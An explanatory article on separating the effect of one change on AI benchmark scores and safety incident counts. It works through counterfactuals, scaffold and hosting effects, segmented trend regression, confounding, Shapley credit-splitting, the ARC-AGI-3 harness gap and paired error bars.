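# Isolating the effect of a single change on AI evaluation scores and safety incident counts

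## What a score and an incident count are made of

Developers and outside analysts track AI models mainly by evaluation scores and incident counts. An evaluation score is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right on a fixed test, called a benchmark. An incident count is the number of harmful or unintended events involving AI systems recorded over some period. Both tend to move when a developer releases a new model, but they also move for reasons unrelated to the model. Finding out how much of a movement came from one change is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with causes rather than association alone.

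Suppose a company replaces a model that scored 60% on a coding test with one that scores 70%, and reported incidents double from 20 to 40 over the same month. The company also rewrote the software around the model, allowed more time per task, signed up more customers and put a "report a problem" button in the app. The new model or any of these other changes could have affected the score, the incident count or both.

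### Observed minus counterfactual

The effect of a change is the observed result minus the counterfactual, which is what the score or count would have been without that change and with all else the same. If the old model would have scored 64% in the new software and with the longer time limit, the new model's effect on the score is 6 points, and the other 4 points came from the set-up.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect as Yt(u) − Yc(u), where u is the thing under study, Yt(u) is its outcome under the change t, and Yc(u) is its outcome under the alternative c. An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative, so "the new model raised the score" means little unless we know what the new model replaced. Holland calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same u the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Because of it, the outcome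 that did not happen always has to be estimated.

Holland describes two ways around this. An experimenter can assume that the thing being measured stays the same between measurements. For example, someone who looks at a lamp before and after flicking its switch can attribute the difference to the switch, which is reasonable unless the lamp was already flickering by itself. Or the experimenter can stop trying to measure the effect on a single unit, and instead expose some units to t and others to c and compare the averages.

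The effect of a single change is easier to isolate in test scores than in incident counts. A model with fixed weights retains nothing between test runs, so an evaluator can run the old model in the new software today and get nearly the score it would have received when the change was made, provided that the company hosting the model has not altered it since. Incident counts are harder because nobody can repeat a past month with the old model in service.

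### The parts of a score

A score depends on the model, the scaffold, the token and time budget, the question set, the grading rule and chance. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, retries and memory during the test. In a newsletter post on the difficulties of benchmarking, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks.

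A score also depends on less conspicuous parts of the evaluation, such as the token limit, the question set and the grading rule. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and some of the companies that host the model allow fewer. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it counted a request that kept returning an error as a wrong answer, so an overloaded server could lower a model's score. Epoch AI doesn't do this in its regular benchmark results.

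Chance also affects scores. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a full rerun of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, with an identical configuration and the temperature at zero. The model solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, so its score rose from 73% to 87%, a larger gain than the ten points in the example above.

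A scaffold can suit one model better than another, so the effects of the model and the scaffold on a score do not simply add up. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, therefore splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs.

Whether the interaction is a nuisance depends on the claim. Someone choosing a product wants the best pairing of model and scaffold, and a good fit between them is part of what they are buying. Someone asking which model is better wants the fit out of the way. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, computed how reliably agent benchmarks support each claim, on a scale where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. For fixed pairings the figure ran from 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying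 models it ran from 0.148 to 0.841. Their formula for models is

reliability = M / (M + I/n + S/k + E/(nk))

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remainder. The test has n tasks and k scaffolds. More tasks shrink every term with an n in it and leave S/k where it was. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

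### The parts of a count

A count of incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share reported and accepted into the record

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as sessions, users or miles. The last factor covers everything between someone noticing an incident and its appearance in a database, including press attention. Two quite different histories can lie behind the same doubling:

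| | Before | After, history A | After, history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| Share detected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those reported and accepted | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 |

In history A, the product became safer per session while twice as many people used it and the new button made reporting easier. In history B, the product became twice as dangerous. The recorded count is 40 in both, so an analyst needs outside information on at least some of the other rows to tell the two histories apart.

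### Jumps and trends

A comparison of one month with another also ignores where the series was already heading. The usual way to allow for that is to fit a line whose height and steepness can both change on a given date:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − t0)D

y is the score or count at time t, a is the starting level, and b is the rise per period under the old trend. The change happens at t0, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The level shift, c, is a one-off jump at t0. The slope change, d, is the new rise per period minus b.

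With a = 40, b = 2 and a change in month 5, the equation gives these scores:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (c = 0, d = 0) | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Level shift (c = 6, d = 0) | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| Slope change (c = 0, d = 3) | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |

The top row is the counterfactual. In the level-shift row, the average rises 14 points, from 45 in the first four months to 59 in the last four, but only 6 of those points come from the change. The other 8 come from the old trend. The level shift and the slope change both give 60 in month 7, so that month's score alone can't distinguish them. After that, the effect of the level shift stays at 6 points, while the effect of the slope change grows by 3 points every month.

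Mistaking an old trend for an effect is an easy error to make with real data. Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues (2014), in *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, re-analysed a programme to improve ambulance care in England. The original researchers had fitted one line through the whole period, found that care was improving, and credited the programme. For stroke patients, the odds of receiving the full set of recommended care did rise about fourfold over the 86 weeks of the programme. But care had been improving beforehand, and the old trend alone would have multiplied the odds by 2.9. The extra slope was too small to distinguish from zero. (That is not proof of no effect: the data were also compatible with a modest one.)

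*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during pandemic school closures, notes that estimating a slope change takes at least two measurements on each side of the date. More are needed to estimate the noise, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

Analysts often model the logarithm of the count, which turns the product of factors into a sum, and include exposure as a known quantity. *Assessment of effectiveness of DAMaN*, the plan for evaluating a malaria programme in the Indian state of Odisha, uses population as the exposure. It also tracks the number of blood specimens examined, which roughly indicates how thoroughly people were looking for cases. The population term alone would not correct for a change in testing.

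### Confounding

The equation shows when a jump happened but not what caused it. If the new model and the new scaffold arrived in the same month, c includes the effects of both. A confounder is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives a stricter definition for comparisons between groups, in which a confounder is a variable that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, that precedes the cause, and whose removal from the comparison reduces the overall bias.

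*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from running AI services, in which a router sends each query to a large or a small model and tends to send hard queries to the large one. Suppose the large model succeeds on 60% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones, while the small model succeeds on 40% and 90%. If 80% of the large model's queries are hard and only 20% of the small model's are, the success rates in the logs will be 67% for the large model and 80% for the small one, so the large model will look 13 points worse even though it is better on both kinds of query.

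In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard. They found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, while the model's architecture accounted for about 4%. Contributors differ in their data, computing power and tuning methods, so score differences between architectures partly reflect differences between the teams that used them.

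Collecting a bigger log from the same router does not fix this, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about grading. If an AI judge favours long answers and no unbiased human labels exist to check it, judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

A change that looks like a confounder can be part of the effect. In history A, if the reporting button would have arrived anyway, the new model's effect on the count depends on why use grew. If the number of sessions would have doubled without the new model, the counterfactual count is 50 (4 million sessions at the old rate, with the new reporting share), and the new model lowered the count by 10. If customers came only because the new model was better, the counterfactual count is 25, and the new model raised the count by 15. In the second case, growth in use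 is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome, and adjusting for it gives the model's effect on the rate per session instead of the count. Someone judging the model's safety probably wants the rate, while someone planning for the total harm wants the count.

### Having an effect and causing a share

Whether a change had an effect is a separate question from what share of a total gain it caused. The example's ten-point gain shows why, once every combination of model and scaffold has a score (leaving the time limit aside):

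| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 64% |
| New model | 63% | 70% |

The new model adds 3 points in the old scaffold and 6 in the new one, so it has an effect, but its share of the 10-point total gain could be either 30% or 60%. Adding up what each change does alone gives 3 + 4 = 7 points, which is less than the total. Adding up what the final score would lose without each change gives 6 + 7 = 13 points, which is more than the total.

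One remedy is the Shapley decomposition, which averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have been made. Here it credits the model with 4.5 points and the scaffold with 5.5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the method to divide progress between better algorithms and more computing power. The shares sum to the total, but the 4.5 comes from a convention for splitting credit, and no single test run would produce it.

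The gap can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much computing power various improvements to language-model training save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements together delivered a 7.9-fold gain. The measured rate of progress also depended on which older design served as the reference.

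Two other figures can be mistaken for causal shares. Höfler warns that a fraction of explained variance does not measure the size of an effect, because it also depends on how much the cause happened to vary in the data. So a team can't tell from the 4% for architecture how much it would gain by switching. For incidents, if a change raises the rate from 40 to 50 per million sessions, a fifth of the new rate is excess. The chance that the change caused any one incident can be higher than 20%, because the excess leaves out incidents that would have happened anyway but that the change brought forward. Höfler calls equating the two a common fallacy.

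The evidence has to fit the question:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did one component change the score? | An experiment that swaps or removes only that component (an ablation) | Whether the effect holds in other set-ups |
| Is one model better than another on this test? | A comparison question by question under the same conditions | Which part of its training made it better |
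| What share of a gain came from each change? | Tests of the changes in every combination | How to divide the interaction |
| Did a series jump or start rising faster? | Repeated measurements on a constant scale, with a fitted trend | What caused it |
| Did a measure lower the incident rate? | Counts with exposure before and after, ideally beside a similar group without the measure | Shifts in detection and reporting, unless someone tracked them |
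| Why did one particular failure happen? | Logs, and attempts to reproduce the failure with the change undone | How common such failures are |

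## Experiments that change one part of the test set-up

The most direct way to measure how a scaffold, time limit or server affects a score is to change only that and rerun the same model on the same tasks. If a model scores 50% with the old scaffold and 58% with the new one, the new scaffold added 8 percentage points for that model on those tasks, within chance variation between runs. The evaluator doesn't need to model a trend or adjust for differences between groups, because the same model produced both scores under conditions the evaluator chose.

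Changing only one part of the set-up is hard. Swapping one scaffold for another usually changes the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Finding out which change mattered takes further runs.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace pre-registered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. The scaffolds were:

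- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles: one plans, one carries out the steps, and one checks the answer and can send it back.
- Plan-then-execute, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools, and then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Each model tried 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times under each scaffold. That makes 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. Most of the missing runs crashed because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's Claude models, and that error struck only in the two structured scaffolds. These are the Level 2 results without the runs that this error affected, worked out from the study's counts:

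| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Best minus worst | The same, counting those runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The headline result, a 28-point gap for Opus, assumes that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. That seems a little generous, because the crashes came in runs long enough that the software had started clearing earlier web requests from the model's memory, and long runs are probably harder. The 14-point figure understates the gap because it assumes that every crashed run would have failed.

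A bigger problem with attributing the 28 points to the design of the loop is that any comparison with ReAct also reflects a difference in tools. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct kept those of the software package it came from, which had a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Comparing the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem, and Opus's scores on them differ by about 1 point. Haiku scores 26 points lower with plan-then-execute than with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scores 11 points higher. The study therefore supports large effects from the loop alone, but not for Opus, which produced its headline result.

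Changing the scaffold also changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 scores 20 points higher than Opus with ReAct but 6 points lower with planner-actor-rater.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. At Level 1 the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally (p < 0.0001), whichever way Starace handled the crashed runs. To save money, Starace ran all the models with their extended reasoning mode switched off, but most people would use it for hard tasks. The answers to the questions are also public, so memorisation may have raised some scores.

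### How much scaffolds matter

Other benchmarks show effects of a similar size. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Scaffolds are also one reason independent scores fall short of developers' own. Epoch AI found that the two sets of scores agree on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, but warns that small differences in set-up can add up to a substantial gap. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples, including Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a public scaffold, and 72–75% with the scaffold of its developer, xAI.

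A gap like that may have causes other than the scaffold, because two organisations' set-ups rarely differ in the scaffold alone. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits together in February 2026, and scores improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It re-ran key models under the new version, so those models remain comparable with each other. But nobody can tell from the before-and-after scores how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

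Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on several agent benchmarks, typically with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In some cases the specialist scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that prices at a given level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases cut costs by as much as around two years of progress would. Changing the scaffold also often changed how models ranked. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order.

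Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In a regression that accounted for price and benchmark, adding scaffold labels improved the fit more than adding model labels. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparisons. Most of the specialist scaffolds ran on a single benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues point out that the data can't separate such a scaffold's general effect from its fit to that benchmark. Only scaffolds that ran on several benchmarks make it possible to separate the two. The results also depend on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many scaffolds would have looked amazing next to a baseline without tools.

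Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment and came to the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, each model once with a shared scaffold called Terminus-2 and once with its developer's own (Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude, Gemini CLI for Gemini). After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between best and worst was 45 points for models but only 9 for scaffolds.

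These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different ranges of models. The eight models ran from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap one, to Claude Opus 4.6, and any scaffold effect will look small next to a range that wide. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar strength. They note that on SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a common scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. (That is a single pair of scaffolds, so it doesn't show what a typical change would do.) Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on how different the models are and how different the scaffolds are. The scaffold matters a great deal to someone choosing between two top models, but little to someone choosing between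 a top model and a tiny one.

### Hardware, hosting and token budgets

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which the model works at a command line, six times with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

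The intermediate settings show that extra resources at first mainly reduced infrastructure failures, but above three times the recommended amount they also made the test easier. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed for infrastructure reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the range expected by chance. Most of the runs saved from infrastructure failure had been heading for a wrong answer anyway. Above three times, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from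 scratch and need less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

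The company that hosts a model can matter far more than the hardware. Epoch AI ran the same open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. One model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which took the figures from Epoch AI's chart. Failed requests counted as wrong answers, and some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the model reasons, although they fairly reflect what a customer would have got.

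An experiment can also go wrong because the setting under study never changes. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Requests to one host, Amazon Bedrock, went through an intermediary and the setting was lost on the way, so all three levels performed the same. An evaluator who had used only Bedrock might have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference. It's worth checking the logs to confirm that the setting varied.

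A token budget affects the score only if models reach it. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, not counting cached text, and has seen models reach the limit only in abnormal cases such as endless loops. Doubling that budget would probably change scores very little. Reasoning effort is a looser budget whose effect can be large but also depends on the scaffold.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

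The best-known recent example is the testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Solving the games in fewer actions earns a higher score. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness. That one keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long it condenses it (a step known as compaction). The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are more informative than the two headline scores:

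| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores come from maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. At equal effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness but has little effect in the Provider Adapter. A plausible reason is that a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at every move, so extra thinking helps make up for the loss.

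Two months earlier, OpenAI had tried much the same change on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The published scores reflect both changes together, so the 25-point gain can't be attributed to either one alone. Two more runs, each with only one of the settings enabled, would have shown whether one of them produced most of the gain.

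Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and attributed the whole 92-point difference to the new model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is still a very large gain. The remaining 37 points came from changing the harness (and the effort setting) after changing the model. We would need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games to know how the 92 points would divide if the harness were changed first.

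### Splitting a gain between two changes

With all four scores in hand, the problem becomes one of arithmetic. Suppose an old model scores 40% in an old scaffold. The new model alone raises this to 50%, the new scaffold alone raises it to 48%, and the two together reach 70%:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

This is a factorial design, in which the evaluator tests every combination of the changes. The separate gains of 10 and 8 fall 12 points short of the total gain of 30, and those 12 points are the interaction:

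interaction = 70 − 50 − 48 + 40 = 12

Some effects appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together. This might happen if the scaffold prompts the model to check its own work and only the new model does this well.

A team that tells the story of its gain in the order in which it made the changes will give the interaction to whichever change came last:

| Order of changes | Credited to the model | Credited to the scaffold |
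|---|---|---|
| Model first | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Scaffold first | 70 − 48 = 22 | 48 − 40 = 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 14 |

The Shapley value gives each change its separate effect plus half the interaction, which is 10 + 6 = 16 points for the model and 8 + 6 = 14 points for the scaffold. With two changes, this is also the average effect of each change across both versions of the other. The new model therefore adds 16 points on average if half of the tests use the old scaffold and half use the new one.

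For n changes the formula is

credit for change i = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S and i) − score(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other changes and s is the number of changes in the set. The weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. Three changes need 8 test combinations and ten need 1,024, so in practice analysts use the method for a handful of changes or estimate it from a sample of orders.

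The split also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose the new scaffold consists of a memory feature and a search tool, and neither has any effect without the other. Listing them separately makes three changes instead of two. The model's credit then falls from 16 points to 14, and the memory feature and search tool get 8 each, even though no score has changed. However the credit is split, a team that already has the new scaffold would lose 22 points by going back to the old model.

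Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Going from no reasoning effort to maximum effort raises Astra's score by 27.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where it starts at 96.7% and can gain at most 3.3. The interaction is therefore large when measured in points. Most of it disappears if we use the ratio of points won to points missed, which maximum effort multiplies by 3.1 in the Standard harness and by 2.4 in the Provider Adapter. However, these ratios become erratic close to 100%. The 99.9% at high effort would count as 14 times better than the 98.6% at maximum effort, which is implausible.

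Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. With 500 independent questions per cell in the example above, the model's average effect would be 16 points, give or take about 4, and the interaction would be 12 points, give or take about 9. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested four models under five scaffolds on compliance with banking conduct rules, had this problem. Averaged over models, the scaffolds all got between 87% and 92% of cases right. The scaffold made a clear difference for two of the four models and none for another. But with 156 cases per cell, the test for interaction gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive at best.

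Variance summaries can also hide an interaction. *MedicalHarness* defines the interaction for a pair as its score minus the score predicted from the average effects of its model and its scaffold. In the 40-to-70 example, the predicted score for the new pair is 67%, so the interaction is 3 points by this definition. It accounts for only 7% of the variance between the four cells, but this corresponds to 12 of the 30 points gained. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a more extreme case from safety benchmarks. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5% of the variance in about 60,000 outcomes, and the scaffold by itself explained less than a third of that. But for one DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, changing the scaffold moved the measured safety by up to 47.5 points.

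### A common scaffold or each model's best

Many evaluators who compare models give every model the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2 for every model to make the comparison fair, and ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on the same grounds. A common scaffold is also easier to maintain and easier for others to reproduce. It removes the temptation to tune the scaffold to the test, which Epoch AI warns is a risk of customising it for each model.

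Using the same scaffold for every model can still favor some models over others. In the GAIA study, Opus ranked well below GPT-5.5 when both used ReAct, but above it when both used planner-actor-rater. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-3. It says its models learn in training to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them in a condition that customers of its products never encounter. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with visible notes. The two organizations are asking different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

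Gundlach and colleagues suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result to find out the most a model can do. To predict how models will do in ordinary use, they suggest fixing the scaffold to the one people will use. On its Terminal-Bench page, Epoch AI reports scores for pairs of model and scaffold, which at least makes clear which model and scaffold each score belongs to.

Reporting the highest of several scores tends to overstate performance. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With ten scaffolds, it will be about 4.6 points too high. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Unequal elicitation, meaning unequal effort to get the best out of each model, is harder to fix. According to Starace, the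 evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its work on how long a task AI can complete, and less on the rest. If a new model gets weeks of tuning and the old one keeps last year's scaffold, the difference between their best scores includes the effect of that tuning.

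## Comparing two model versions on the same questions

A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in its training data, its training methods and sometimes its size. Outsiders can't undo these changes one at a time, but they can run both versions on the same questions with the same scaffold and settings. If the new version scores higher, it may be better at the task, or the gain may come from chance or from test contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Using more questions and more runs reduces the role of chance but doesn't address contamination, which needs a different check.

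### Error bars and paired differences

Suppose the old version answers 350 of 500 questions correctly (70%) and the new one answers 365 (73%). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have drawn on. Another sample would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error (SE) estimates how different they would typically be. For questions with right or wrong answers,

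SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. That gives 2.05 points for the old version and 1.99 for the new one. If the versions had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 1.99²) = 2.85 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the gain would be 3 points, give or take 5.6.

This margin is too wide, because both versions answered the same 500 questions. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, and most of that cancels when we subtract one from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the versions question by question:

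| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 325 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 110 |

The new version gained 40 questions and lost 25. If g is the number gained and l the number lost, the paired standard error is

SE = √( [ (g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)² ] / n ) = √( (0.13 − 0.0009) / 500 ) = 1.61 points

The margin falls to about 3.1 points, so the 3-point gain is still not quite distinguishable from zero. The 65 questions on which the versions differ lead to the same conclusion. If neither version were better, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time.

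This doesn't mean that the new version is no better. Three points remains the best estimate, and the data are compatible with a gain of 6. The test is simply too short: with 500 questions and this much disagreement between versions, an evaluator would miss a real 3-point gain slightly more than half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

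questions, where V is the variance of the question-by-question differences (0.1291 here). That comes to about 1,100. Miller gets 969 with slightly different assumptions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

The margin also depends on how many questions changed in each direction, which the two total scores don't reveal:

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Net gain | 95% margin |
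|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3 points | ±1.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 3 points | ±3.1 |
| 100 | 85 | 3 points | ±5.3 |

Developers often publish only the totals. In that case, readers can use the standard error of a single model's score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the two are usually close. This rule of thumb gives a margin of 4.0 points for the example, slightly wider than the true margin because these two versions agree more often than most pairs do. For a model that scores 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it gives 3.8 points, so a lead of a point or two from one run of each model is weak evidence that one model is better.

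### Related questions, small tests and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that questions are independent of each other, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each passage, rather than each question, as an independent sample. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

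For a paired comparison, the clustered formula is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

where dᵢ is 1 for a question gained, −1 for a question lost and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the average. Suppose that the 500 questions in the example belong to 100 passages with five questions each, and that the new version gained all the questions on eight passages and lost all those on five. The scores are still 70% and 73%, but the margin rises from 3.1 points to 7.0, the same as for a test of 100 questions.

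The margin is also less reliable on small tests, because its 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a model gets every question right, because p(1 − p) and the margin are then both zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly, both run from about 84% to 100%.

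Models also give different answers to the same question from run to run. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. With K answers to each question from both versions,

variance of the measured gain = ( ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K ) / n

where ω² measures how much the real gain varies between questions, and the two σ² terms measure how much each version's answers vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

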